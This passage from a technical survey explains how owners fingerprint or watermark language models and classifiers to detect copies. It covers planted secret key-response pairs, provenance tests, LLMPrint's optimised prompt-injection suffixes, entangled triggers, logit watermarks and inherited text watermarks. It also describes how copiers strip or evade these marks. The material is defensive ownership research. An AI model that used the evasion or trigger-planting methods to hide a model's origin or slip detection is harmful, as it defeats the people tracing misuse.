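To choose the response, the owner ranks the possible next tokens by their probability under the unmarked model, skips the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least 0.8, and picks at random from the next three. Suppose the key is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", and the model gives "in" a probability of 0.70, "for" 0.12, "as" 0.05, "during" 0.03 and "within" 0.02. The first two add up to 0.82, so the owner picks one of the other three. Responses chosen this way had an average probability of 0.014 in the unmarked model. A token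 chosen at random from the whole vocabulary would be far less likely, and forcing the model to produce it would disturb its other behaviour more.

Two safeguards limit the remaining damage. A quarter of the training data is text sampled from the original model, and each training step ends by pulling the weights back towards their original values:

θ ← (1 − λ) · θ′ + λ · θ₀.

Here θ′ is the result of an ordinary gradient step, θ₀ is the original model, and λ is 0.75.

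In this way, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. With English keys and random responses, the scores dropped noticeably after 256 pairs. They then fine-tuned the marked models on the Alpaca instruction set. In a model with 8,192 pairs, over 60% survived, or more than 4,900. In a model with 1,024 pairs, 77% survived. Without the safeguards, 97% survived, but the model's average benchmark score fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

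Owners have good reasons to want thousands of pairs. Using a pair to prove ownership may reveal its key, after which other services can block it, so Nasery and colleagues assume that each pair works only once. More pairs also lower the false-positive rate. If the owner picks each response at random from k tokens and keeps the choices secret, an unrelated model gives any particular response with probability at most 1/k. For M pairs and a threshold of m matches, they derive

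false-positive rate ≤ exp[ −(2/M) · (m − M/k)² ].

With k = 3, a threshold of 6 matches out of 10 gives a bound of 24%, which is too high to be useful, but 60 out of 100 lowers it to less than one in a million. The bound also holds for an unmarked copy of the same base model, because the owner's choice among the three tokens had no effect on that copy.

### What later changes do to the pairs

An independent retest had much worse results. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, planted both random-looking and natural-language pairs in three models with one to eight billion weights, then fine-tuned each model in six ways. They ran each detection test five times and called a mark reliable if it showed up every time. Each kind of pair was reliable in 1 of the 18 fine-tuned models. The groups used different models and training settings,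 so these results don't refute the earlier ones. But survival clearly depends on how the model is fine-tuned, and an owner can't control how someone else does that.

Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, does less harm to the marks. Both kinds of pair survived 8-bit quantisation in all three models. At 4 bits, the random-looking pairs were still reliable in all three models, but the natural-language pairs were reliable in only one. Setting half the weights to zero, another way to save memory, removed both kinds of mark in all three models. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which generates the weights for a mark from a text description, also found that its marks survived quantisation and that most survived fine-tuning.

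Even an unmodified copy can fail the test if the service adds a system prompt, a hidden instruction placed before the user's message. In Nasery and colleagues' experiments, adding a system prompt reduced the share of correct responses from 99% to 55%. Including system prompts in the training that planted the pairs raised the share to 98.5%.

Merging averages the weights of two models with the same architecture. When Nasery and colleagues merged a marked Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned relative, 86% of the pairs survived if the marked model contributed 70% of the average, 61% if it contributed half, and 11% if it contributed a fifth. A merge that nearly erases the mark therefore also discards most of the marked model.

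The evidence on other schemes conflicts. *DNF* (2026) tested Mistral models and found that HashChain's natural-language pairs largely vanished when models were mixed in roughly equal parts, while Xu and colleagues' pairs lasted longer. *ForgetMark* (2026), which also used Mistral models, found Xu and colleagues' pairs partly resilient too. But in *KinGuard* (2026), merging a marked Llama 2 with a mathematics model quickly erased them. The choice of model may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

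Some recent designs don't use fixed pairs. *KinGuard* plants the mark as a body of knowledge, and nearly all of it survived those merges. *ForgetMark* makes the model forget chosen facts. The forgetting also holds up well under merging, but further fine-tuning gradually brings the facts back. Gloaguen and colleagues trained models to carry a watermark only when the prompt is in French. The owner sends 1,000 French prompts, for about 20 cents, and tests all the replies together, so a change that weakens the watermark in each reply may still leave enough to detect across all of them. Gloaguen and colleagues detected the watermark reliably after every change they tried, including fine-tuning on French conversations.

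### Comparing answers with a candidate teacher

The owner must add all these marks before release. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, look for a natural fingerprint instead. Fine-tuning usually leaves many of a model's answers unchanged, so they test whether a student agrees with its teacher more often than with other models.

The verifier sends T short random prompts to the suspect g and the candidate teacher f, and records the most likely next token from each. The agreement is

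μ = (1/T) · Σⱼ 1[ f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ) ],

where the bracket counts 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The prompts should not have an obvious continuation. Nearly every model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way, so agreement on it reveals nothing.

No fixed level of agreement shows descent, because unrelated models also agree on many prompts. The verifier therefore measures the suspect's agreement with a set of control models, which should resemble the candidate but not be ancestors of the suspect. It names the candidate only if μ is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with every control. A standard two-proportion test gives a p-value for each control. The Holm–Bonferroni correction compares the smallest of the m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

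If a suspect agrees with the candidate on 500 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 400, the difference is 4.5 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.000004. If it agreed with the candidate on only 420, the difference would be 0.9 standard errors, which is not significant. But with 10,000 prompts, the same rates of 42% and 40% would differ by 2.9 standard errors, which is significant. A difference that small might arise only because the suspect learned from data similar to the candidate's, and with enough prompts the test will detect it even if the suspect was not derived from the candidate.

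Nikolić and colleagues collected popular models from Hugging Face, a public repository, into two benchmarks. One had 100 students and 10 pre-trained models with one to four billion weights each. The other had 383 students and 57 pre-trained models with under a billion weights each. Every pre-trained model served as both a candidate and a control. Precision is the share of named teachers that are correct, and recall is the share of students whose teacher the test finds.

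| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones. More prompts could not have helped much, because the true teacher had the highest agreement for only 93% of the larger models and 89% of the smaller ones. When the verifier suspected one particular teacher from the start, precision was close to 100%.

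Most of the 531 models in the benchmark of smaller models were students, so precision would be lower in a collection where students are rare. The choice of controls affects precision even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which included specialised models for medicine and code. A coding model agrees with any other coding model more than with general ones, so a verifier who includes no coding models among the controls will mistake shared subject matter for descent.

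### Prompts on the edge between two answers

Random prompts mostly measure how similar two models are in general. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, construct prompts on which the teacher's behaviour is more distinctive. Prompt injection uses crafted text to make a model do something other than its normal task. Their method, LLMPrint, uses these injections to create hundreds of small preferences between arbitrary tokens.

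Each prompt starts with "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with a suffix that the verifier optimises for a chosen pair of tokens, w⁺ and w⁻. Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the scores the teacher gives them as its first output token. The optimisation minimises

−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α · |z⁺ − z⁻| + β · R,

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and α and β are constants. The opening term rewards a preference for w⁺, and the term with α keeps that preference small. When α is below 0.5, the two balance at z⁺ − z⁻ = log[(1 − α)/α]. With α = 0.4, for example, w⁺ would be 1.5 times as likely as w⁻. The penalty R is zero only if w⁺ is at least as likely as all tokens outside the pair combined, so that the model actually chooses one of the two often enough for the verifier to see which it prefers.

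A small preference is useful because an unrelated model would share it only by chance. Fine-tuning can reverse a preference this small, so the verifier uses about 300 prompts and counts how many preferences the suspect shares with the teacher. If the suspect's service returns probabilities, one query per prompt is enough. If it returns only text, the verifier repeats each prompt 100 times and checks which of the two tokens appears more often.

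The threshold is μ + z · s, where μ and s are now the mean and standard deviation of the agreement for models known to be unrelated, and z sets how strict the test is. If unrelated models shared 50% of the preferences on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, then with z = 3 the threshold would be 59%.

Hu and colleagues tested five teachers against 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised models. The test used text alone and identified 87% to 96% of each teacher's fine-tuned students and 81% to 98% of its quantised copies, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%. The fine-tuned students it missed had often lost much of their general ability. For example, the missed students of one Mistral model scored about 20% lower than their teacher on standard benchmarks.

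### Shared wrong answers

An optimised suffix may depend on the exact text around it, which services often change. Chat models take each message inside a template that marks the speaker and sometimes adds a system prompt, while base models usually take plain text. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reduces this sensitivity by using multiple-choice questions and recording only which option the model picks.

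To build the fingerprint, Stemma asks the teacher 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. It presents the four options in four different orders, so that each option appears once under each letter, and keeps a question if

- the teacher picks the same option in more than half of the orders;
- that option is wrong;
- on average, the teacher gives it at least as high a probability as the best alternative; and
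- an unrelated model picks it in fewer than half of the orders.

Stemma then ranks the remaining questions, favouring those where the teacher is most confident and the unrelated model is least likely to give the same answer, and keeps the top 40. A stable and unusual mistake is harder to explain by coincidence than a correct answer, which any competent model might give. This method resembles the baseline that Godinot and colleagues used for image classifiers, except that Stemma also filters out mistakes that other models share.

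The suspect answers the 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the teacher's recorded mistakes. An unreadable answer counts as a mismatch. In one example with Qwen-2.5-7B as the teacher, its instruction-tuned student made the same choice on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10. With 40 random questions, the student matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21, so most of the gap came from choosing the questions well.

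Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of teacher and suspect, drawn from 56 public models. The suspects included fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. Some were "distilled" versions, which here meant copies of the base model trained further on another model's answers. For these, the test traces the base model whose weights were copied, not the model that supplied the answers. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time (the AUC). At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 87.8% of related pairs. That rate amounts to about seven false alarms among the 672 unrelated pairs, so the threshold depends on very few cases. A verifier would also have to set the threshold before seeing the suspect.

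LLMPrint and Model Provenance Testing did little better than chance in the same experiment, with AUCs of 0.516 and 0.556. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between plain prompts and chat templates. When they sent plain prompts to every model, Model Provenance Testing reached an AUC of 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965, but at a false-positive rate of 1% Stemma identified 90% of related pairs, against 82% for the best of the other methods. A verifier who can control the prompt format may therefore do nearly as well by comparing next tokens, but the service often sets the format. When Zhang and colleagues varied system prompts, sampling settings and retrieved documents, Stemma identified 93.5% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

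Two 2026 papers use natural fingerprints. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* also counts matches with recorded answers that differ from the model's normal ones, but keeps its prompts private. *SetPrint* compares how a model's responses change across sets of modified prompts and outperformed the other methods of its kind on a shared benchmark.

Much simpler signals provide less information about descent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used the distribution of single-token answers to assign 165 commercially served models to their documented families. The assignments were correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. This is far from enough to identify a particular teacher, but the same data worked better for checking whether a service runs the model it advertises.

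### Cost, secrecy and models already released

The methods differ greatly in how much work they need before and during a test.

| Method | Preparation | Queries to the suspect | Works on a model already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: secret pairs | Under a minute of training | 10 | No |
| Gloaguen and colleagues: watermark in French | Fine-tuning the teacher | 1,000 | No |
| Nikolić and colleagues: next-token agreement | Choosing and querying control models | 500 to 3,000 | Yes |
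| Hu and colleagues: LLMPrint | About 60 GPU-hours | 300 with probabilities, 30,000 with text only | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues: Stemma | About 4.5 minutes | 160 | Yes |

With the three natural fingerprints, the verifier doesn't have to be the teacher's owner. Model Provenance Testing needs only the candidate teacher's answers. Stemma also needs the teacher's output probabilities, and LLMPrint needs the teacher's weights, but anyone can obtain both for an open-weight model.

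Planted pairs depend on secrecy because a service that learns a key can block it. A service may also recognise some keys on its own. Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to distinguish fingerprint queries from ordinary ones, and it caught the random-looking keys but none of the natural-language keys or French prompts. A filter for unnatural text blocked 19% of Hu and colleagues' optimised suffixes, but the rest were enough to identify most students.

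Natural fingerprints need some secrecy too. An attacker who knew all of LLMPrint's prompts and token pairs could train a student to evade the test completely, but one who knew only the general method could hide almost none of the students. Stemma's questions come from a public collection, so a student's maker could change its answers to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest private questions instead. The verifier can replace an exposed natural fingerprint at any time, but an owner who runs out of secret pairs can't add more to copies that others already hold.

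Planted pairs, unlike natural fingerprints, can distinguish copies of the same model. An owner who supplies a model to several companies can give each copy a different set of pairs and find out which one leaked. Companies might try to evade this by comparing their copies and suppressing any answer on which they differ. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each pair to a random subset of the copies, so that any small group of companies will share some pairs without knowing which. In their experiments with 2,048 copies and three colluding companies, they almost always identified at least one of the three once each copy held about 500 pairs.

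## Marks in a classifier that distilled copies inherit

The tests for copied layers and fine-tuned base models depend on copied weights, which a distilled student lacks. To trace distilled copies, an owner can instead give the teacher a mark that appears in its answers.

### Why ordinary triggers disappear

As in the checkerboard example, a student trained on ordinary inputs never learns how the teacher responds to the trigger. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, built a network small enough to follow this by hand. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if they add up to more than 1. The owner also wants it to answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. If R(x) stands for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the teacher computes

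R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answers 1 if the result is positive. For ordinary inputs this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it should. When x₂ = −1 it equals x₁, so the answer is 1 for any positive x₁.

A student trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs learned 0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1. This nearly matches the teacher's function on ordinary inputs, but at x₂ = −1 it is at most −0.04, so the student answers 0. The student did not inherit the trigger, even though the teacher's term R(x₂ + 2), which makes the trigger work, also contributes to every ordinary answer.

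Jia and colleagues then trained a small network on handwritten digits, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. Digits with the square activated fewer neurons than ordinary digits, and mostly different ones. The network had roughly split into two parts, and ordinary queries activate only one of them.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) confirms the loss for ordinary neural networks and for hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each input as a very long vector. On all four datasets, students trained only on the teacher's top labels agreed closely with the teacher and classified about as well, but their responses to the triggers fell to chance.

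### Tying the trigger to the task

Jia and colleagues' remedy, Entangled Watermark Embedding, trains the teacher to recognise marked inputs by the same features as real members of some class. The owner might take pictures of the digit 1, add a small square, and label them "9". During training, the owner measures how well each layer separates these marked 1s from real 9s, using the soft nearest neighbour loss:

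SNNL = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ].

Here xᵢ is the layer's list of features for input i. The sum over j covers the other inputs in the same group as i (marked 1s or real 9s), and the sum over k covers every input except i. The constant T sets how quickly an input's influence falls with distance.

Take two marked 1s and two real 9s. If the two groups are far apart, each input's only close neighbour belongs to its own group, the fraction is nearly 1, and the loss is nearly 0. If all four are equally far from one another, only one of each input's three neighbours belongs to its group. The fraction is then 1/3 and the loss is log 3, or about 1.1. A high value therefore means that the groups overlap, which is what the owner wants, so the full training objective subtracts it:

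L = classification loss − κ · Σₗ SNNLₗ.

The sum is over the layers, and κ is the weight the owner gives the mark relative to accuracy. Training alternates between several batches of ordinary data, with κ set to 0, and one batch of marked 1s and real 9s.

The reasoning is that a student has to learn to recognise 9s, and if it does so in the teacher's way, it will also label marked 1s as "9". But this is not guaranteed. The toy network's trigger also shared a neuron with the task and still disappeared. A student can learn other features that fit the same answers, and experiments are needed to measure how often it learns the teacher's.

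Jia and colleagues had each teacher label its own training data, then trained a student with the same architecture on the labeled data. The table gives the share of marked inputs that students put in the target class, minus the share for a model without the mark.

| Task | Ordinary trigger | Entangled trigger | Accuracy the teacher lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 |
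| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 |
| Spoken words (Speech Commands) | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 |
| Clothing, with a ResNet | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 |

On average, the students kept 38.4% of the entangled marks and 5.8% of the ordinary ones, and the teachers lost 0.81 points of accuracy. The last three rows are for ResNets, whose layers pass on their input alongside their output. Jia and colleagues think this keeps the trigger easy to separate from the real class. The method also works less well when there are many classes.

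Even a weak mark can be enough for a statistical test. Jia and colleagues assume that an unrelated ten-class model gives the target label to at most 10% of marked inputs. At that rate, the chance of getting 16 or more target labels in 100 queries is 4%, while a student with a success rate of 18.7% would average about 19. They calculate that the owner can claim ownership of the CIFAR-10 students with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries, and that 30 queries are enough once the success rate exceeds 23%.

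However, 95% confidence allows a false-positive rate of 5%. Lowering that to one in a million would take several hundred queries for a typical CIFAR-10 student. Some students would be impossible to identify, because the success rate on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 12 points. The 10% assumption also depends on the trigger. A horizontal line near the top of a 1 makes it look like a 7, so an owner who chose that trigger and the label "7" would accuse innocent models.

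A student's maker who knows the method can try to undo it by training the student to keep suspected marks apart from the suspected target class. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, this lowered the success rate from 49% to 23% when the maker guessed the wrong pair of classes and to 6% when the guess was right. With ten classes, there are 90 possible pairs. Refusing unusual queries may be easier. One standard outlier detector caught 99.9% of the marked inputs, but it also rejected enough ordinary ones to lower the student's accuracy by 7 points.

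### Triggers blended from two classes

Later work in the first family of repairs mainly changed the marked inputs. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes each one entirely from ordinary material. For example, it pastes part of an aeroplane picture onto a picture of a car and labels the result "bird". The student's maker will probably query the teacher with plenty of aeroplanes, cars and birds, so the student learns about all three.

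The training combines four aims:

- The utility loss keeps the teacher accurate on its normal task.
- The combination loss keeps its output for a blended image close to its outputs for real aeroplanes and real cars, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.
- The verification loss makes it label the blend "bird".
- The evasion loss makes it label aeroplanes and cars blended in any other way as one of those two, so that only the owner's recipe gives "bird".

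The second and third aims conflict, so an algorithm adjusts the weights on the four losses during training. In a test on CIFAR-10, the verification and combination losses were both necessary. Students gave the chosen label to 76% of the blends when the teacher had trained with both losses, 27% with the verification loss alone and 1% with the combination loss alone. The evasion loss cut the share of other blends that the teacher labeled "bird" from 52% to 5%.

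Lv and colleagues report an average success rate of 83% in students across pictures, text and speech, and treat 30% as the threshold for an accusation. The advantage over Entangled Watermark Embedding was greatest when the student's maker didn't know the teacher's architecture, which is often the case. When they distilled a ResNet-18 into a GoogLeNet, the student kept 84% of the blended marks but only 3% of the entangled ones. In other pairs of different architectures, students kept 55% to 75% of the blended marks.

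The choice of queries used to train a student had little effect on how many marks it inherited. Students that learned from a CIFAR-10 teacher's answers to other collections of photographs kept 65% to 98% of the marks. The student that kept 65% classified only 23% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it would be of little use as a copy.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, optimise for inheritance directly. They distil a simulated student alongside the teacher, measure how badly it responds to the triggers, and adjust the teacher to reduce that error. If θ_T and θ_S are the weights of teacher and student, the chain rule gives the required gradient:

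∂L/∂θ_T = (∂L/∂θ_S) · (∂θ_S/∂θ_T).

The second factor describes how changing the teacher alters what the student learns from the teacher's answers. In a CIFAR-10 test, the success rate in real students rose sharply after one pass through the data, while the teacher's accuracy dipped slightly and then recovered. The method must start with a trained teacher. When both networks began with random weights, the teacher was stuck at 36% accuracy after 30 passes.

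### A wave in the class probabilities

The second family of repairs adds a faint signal to the probabilities the teacher returns for every query, instead of relying on triggers. Whoever trains the student therefore can't avoid the signal by leaving out certain queries.

Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, use a cosine wave. The owner's key consists of a target class, a frequency f and a random list of numbers v, one for each pixel value. For an image x, the owner multiplies each pixel by its number and adds up the results to get p(x). If q is the original probability of the target class, the teacher returns

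q′ = [ q + ε · (1 + cos(f · p(x))) ] / (1 + 2ε),

where ε sets the strength of the mark. The other classes share an opposite wave, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

With ε = 0.05 and an original probability of 0.90, the returned value varies between 0.82 and 0.91 depending on p(x). Someone without v would see only slightly noisy confidence values. The student is trained to reproduce these values, including the wave. Charette and colleagues prove a lower bound on the wave's strength in the student that rises as the student matches its teacher more closely, so a faithful copy also carries a strong mark.

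To test a suspect, the owner sends it images and records the probability of the target class, keeping only the more confident answers. The owner then sorts the answers by p(x) and calculates how much of their variation each frequency explains, using a periodogram, a tool astronomers use for unevenly timed observations. The score is the average power near f divided by the average power elsewhere. Charette and colleagues could reliably detect the peak from 100 answers for a student of one marked teacher. The peak disappeared when they used the wrong v.

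The test images come from the student's own training data, which the owner can obtain by storing all queries to the service. Using these images may be essential at high frequencies. The test still worked well with f = 1,000,000, where a barely visible change to an image moves it through many cycles of the wave. A student is unlikely to have learned such a function in general, and probably memorised the values for its training images instead.

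To test detection, Charette and colleagues ranked 10 students of each marked teacher among 100 other models by the strength of the wave. With a single teacher, their method did about as well as DAWN, an earlier method that gives deliberately wrong answers to a small secret share of queries. They kept the teachers' loss of accuracy within 1%. But a ranking doesn't provide a threshold for judging a single suspect. Accuracy also depends only on the top label, and at ε = 0.2 the wave moves the target class's probability by up to 29 points, which would matter to any customer who relies on the confidence values.

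### Naming the device that leaked

An owner who installs the same teacher on thousands of devices may want to know which device a student came from. *PDF* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a separate mark for each device from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing variations into a string of bits. The device can regenerate its key when needed, so it doesn't have to store it.

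They add the key to the teacher's logits, the raw class scores before the conversion to probabilities. With one bit kᵢ per class, the change to logit i is

δᵢ = ε · (1 − 2kᵢ),

so a 0 adds ε and a 1 subtracts it. With ε = 0.05, the probability of a class with a 0 rises by about 10.5% relative to that of a class with a 1. The student trains to match the altered logits.

The owner decodes the key by subtracting the original teacher's logits from the student's. Suppose the average differences for four classes are +0.04, −0.06, −0.03 and +0.05. The signs give the key 0110. In practice, Lyu and colleagues estimate the bits with a small neural network, which they train on simulated differences so that they don't need a real student for every device. They then choose the registered key that differs from the estimate in the fewest bits. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.02, this last step reduced the share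 of wrong keys from 75% to 15%.

The first paper simulated the keys. In a follow-up, *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a key on a programmable chip, where each bit records which of two nominally identical oscillators runs faster. They also distilled between different architectures. The table combines results from both papers. CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-50 are versions of the task with 20 and 50 classes.

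| Teacher and student | Task | ε | Wrong device named | Student accuracy (without mark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 55% | 81.6% (82.4%) |
| | | 0.02 | 15% | 81.7% |
| | | 0.05 | 0% | 81.2% |
| Transformer, convolutional | CIFAR-20 | 0.05 | 44% | 70.8% (70.8%) |
| | | 0.10 | 0% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional, transformer | CIFAR-20 | 0.05 | 50% | 50.2% (50.7%) |
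| | | 0.09 | 0% | 50.2% |
| Convolutional, convolutional | CIFAR-50 | 0.02 | 45% | 52.4% (52.4%) |
| | | 0.05 | 0% | 53.2% |

Recovery goes from poor to perfect over a narrow range of ε, with little loss of accuracy. A mark in the features of an image encoder also survived 50 more epochs of training on the same kind of images. The same amount of training on a different dataset lowered the share of devices identified correctly to about 90%.

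Ten classes with one bit each allow only 1,024 keys. Using eight levels per logit instead of two stores three bits in each, which allows about a billion keys. But the levels are harder to tell apart, so the mark has to be stronger. The 30-bit keys needed ε = 0.4, and the students' accuracy then varied from run to run with a standard deviation of up to 16.5 points.

The hardware evidence is weaker than it looks because all the identities in the follow-up come from a single chip. Lyu and colleagues measured 1,024 bits and cut them into shorter keys to represent different devices, so they have not tested how reliably keys from different chips differ.

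The error rates also come from students of marked teachers. The decoder always returns the nearest registered device, even if the suspect is unrelated to all of them, so the owner would need to set a maximum distance for a match. If an unrelated model produced random bits, it would still match one of 100 registered 10-bit keys exactly about 10% of the time. Longer keys largely solve this. With 20 registered 50-bit keys, the chance that random bits come within eight bits of any key is about 1 in 86,000.

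In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) design their test so that its false-positive rate can be calculated. They derive 64 random bits from a secret key and count how many the suspect model reproduces. An unrelated model should get each bit right with probability 1/2, so 46 correct bits give a p-value of 0.0003. They plant the bits in both the logits and the internal features, because some services return features instead of probabilities. In tests with CIFAR-100, every student inherited only the mark in the output it had imitated. Marking lowered the teachers' accuracy by 1.3 points.

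### Several teachers, true labels and top labels

A student's maker can weaken a mark by averaging the answers of several teachers. This easily defeats DAWN, since seven teachers' correct answers outweigh one teacher's wrong answer. The cosine wave survives, but if one of N teachers carries it, its height in the average falls to 1/N of the original. With eight teachers, the 9-point swing in the earlier example shrinks to about 1 point. The owner can compensate with a larger ε and more queries. Charette and colleagues needed about 1,000 answers for eight teachers, but their method then ranked students much better than DAWN did.

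Several owners can also mark their teachers independently. Each wave looks like noise in a test for another, and Charette and colleagues could still identify the individual marks when every teacher in the average had one. The hardware keys are less suited to this because averaging the logits from two devices would cancel the changes wherever the two keys differ, which for random keys is about half the bits.

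Makers who have correctly labelled data often train on it alongside the teacher's answers. This dilutes the wave, because the true labels don't contain it. When Charette and colleagues weighted the labels and the teacher's answers equally, detection remained very good with up to four teachers, but with eight the owner had to give up more accuracy. In a follow-up, Lyu and colleagues also trained classifiers partly on true labels and still recovered the keys.

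Returning only the top label weakens the mark far more. A change of 0.05 to each logit changes the top label only when the two leading classes are almost tied, so almost none of the signal reaches the student. Karim and colleagues exclude this case from their claims. Lv and colleagues found that their mark, which uses blended triggers, also did not survive in students trained on top labels alone. They attribute this to top labels carrying less information than probabilities about the boundaries between classes.

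They argue that students trained on top labels alone are usually worse copies, which would make the gap less serious. But the students in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* learned this way and were still competitive with their teachers. An owner who hides the probabilities to make copying harder may therefore lose the mark without preventing the copying. DAWN should still work here because its wrong answers are labels that the student learns, but honest customers also receive some of them.

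## Watermarked text and the models trained on it

A classifier that returns only its top label gives a student little from which to inherit a mark. Each token in a text answer is also a single choice with no probability attached, but an answer contains hundreds of tokens, and a watermark can influence most of them. Companies watermark text mainly so that people can recognise it as machine-written. Google uses a watermark in its Gemini chatbots, and Anthropic puts one in text from Claude models released since August 2026, according to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026). *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text inherits a weak form of the watermark, which the teacher's owner can detect.

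### Green lists

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software running the model draws a token from those probabilities. A green-list watermark biases the draw. The software feeds a secret key and the last k tokens (the context) into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. This number selects a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the green list. The software adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens before drawing. The next position has a different context, and therefore a different green list.

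Suppose k is 2, the text ends in "weather is", and the model gives "nice" a probability of 50%, "cold" 30% and "mild" 20%. If only "cold" is green and δ is 3, the odds of "cold" rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and its probability goes from 30% to 90%. The watermark has much less effect on predictable text. If the model gives "Angeles" a probability of 99.9% after "Los", the same δ still leaves it at 98%, even if all other tokens are green.

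The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. In ordinary text each token is green with probability γ, so the count follows a binomial distribution. If γ is 1/2 and 65 of 100 tokens are green, the p-value is about 0.002. The best-known scheme of this kind is KGW, from 2023.

### Watermarks that only change the draw

Adding δ makes the model use less likely words more often, which can lower the quality of the text. Sampling-based watermarks leave the probabilities alone and replace the source of randomness. In the Gumbel-max scheme, the key and the context give each token v a pseudorandom number R_v between 0 and 1, and the software picks

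x = argmaxᵥ R_v^(1/p_v),

where p_v is the model's probability for v. If "cold" has a probability of 0.7 and a random number of 0.4, and "mild" has 0.3 and 0.9, the two values are 0.27 and 0.70, so the software writes "mild". Averaged over all possible keys, "mild" wins exactly 30% of the time. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for the tokens in the text. Each token contributes 1 on average in ordinary text, but "mild" contributes 2.3 here, because the watermark favours tokens with high random numbers.

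One disadvantage is that the same prompt always produces the same answer. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. Google's SynthID-Text instead runs a knockout tournament among tokens sampled from the model and uses the key to decide each match.

These schemes also need some uncertainty in the text. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite short programs with a Gumbel-max watermark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their detector found the watermark in almost none of the rewritten programs.

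### Why a student keeps a weak bias

The guarantee about average probabilities holds over all keys, but a service uses only one or two. The watermark therefore keeps favoring the same tokens after a given context, and a student can learn to prefer them.

In the green-list example, if "weather is" appears 200 times in the training text, "cold" follows it about 180 times instead of 60. The student learns to expect "cold" there without learning the key, or even that a green list exists. The list for "climate is" comes from a different hash, so the student learns nothing about it from these examples. The context also has to be common for the student to inherit the bias. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found almost no inherited bias after contexts that each made up less than about one in 20,000 of those in the training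 data.

Sander and colleagues call the inherited bias radioactivity, a term from earlier work on marked images. This bias is hard to detect in a student's ordinary output. Suppose γ is 0.25 and the student picks green tokens 26% of the time after contexts that appeared in its watermarked training text. An owner who counts only those positions needs about 34,000 tokens to expect a p-value of 10⁻⁵. If only a tenth of the student's text follows such contexts and the owner counts every position, the green share is 25.1%, and the owner needs about 3.4 million tokens.

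### Four kinds of access

Sander and colleagues designed tests for four situations, which depend on whether the owner has the suspect model's weights and kept the text that the student's maker received. An owner can keep this text if the maker used an identifiable account, but the researchers consider it more realistic that the maker hid among other customers.

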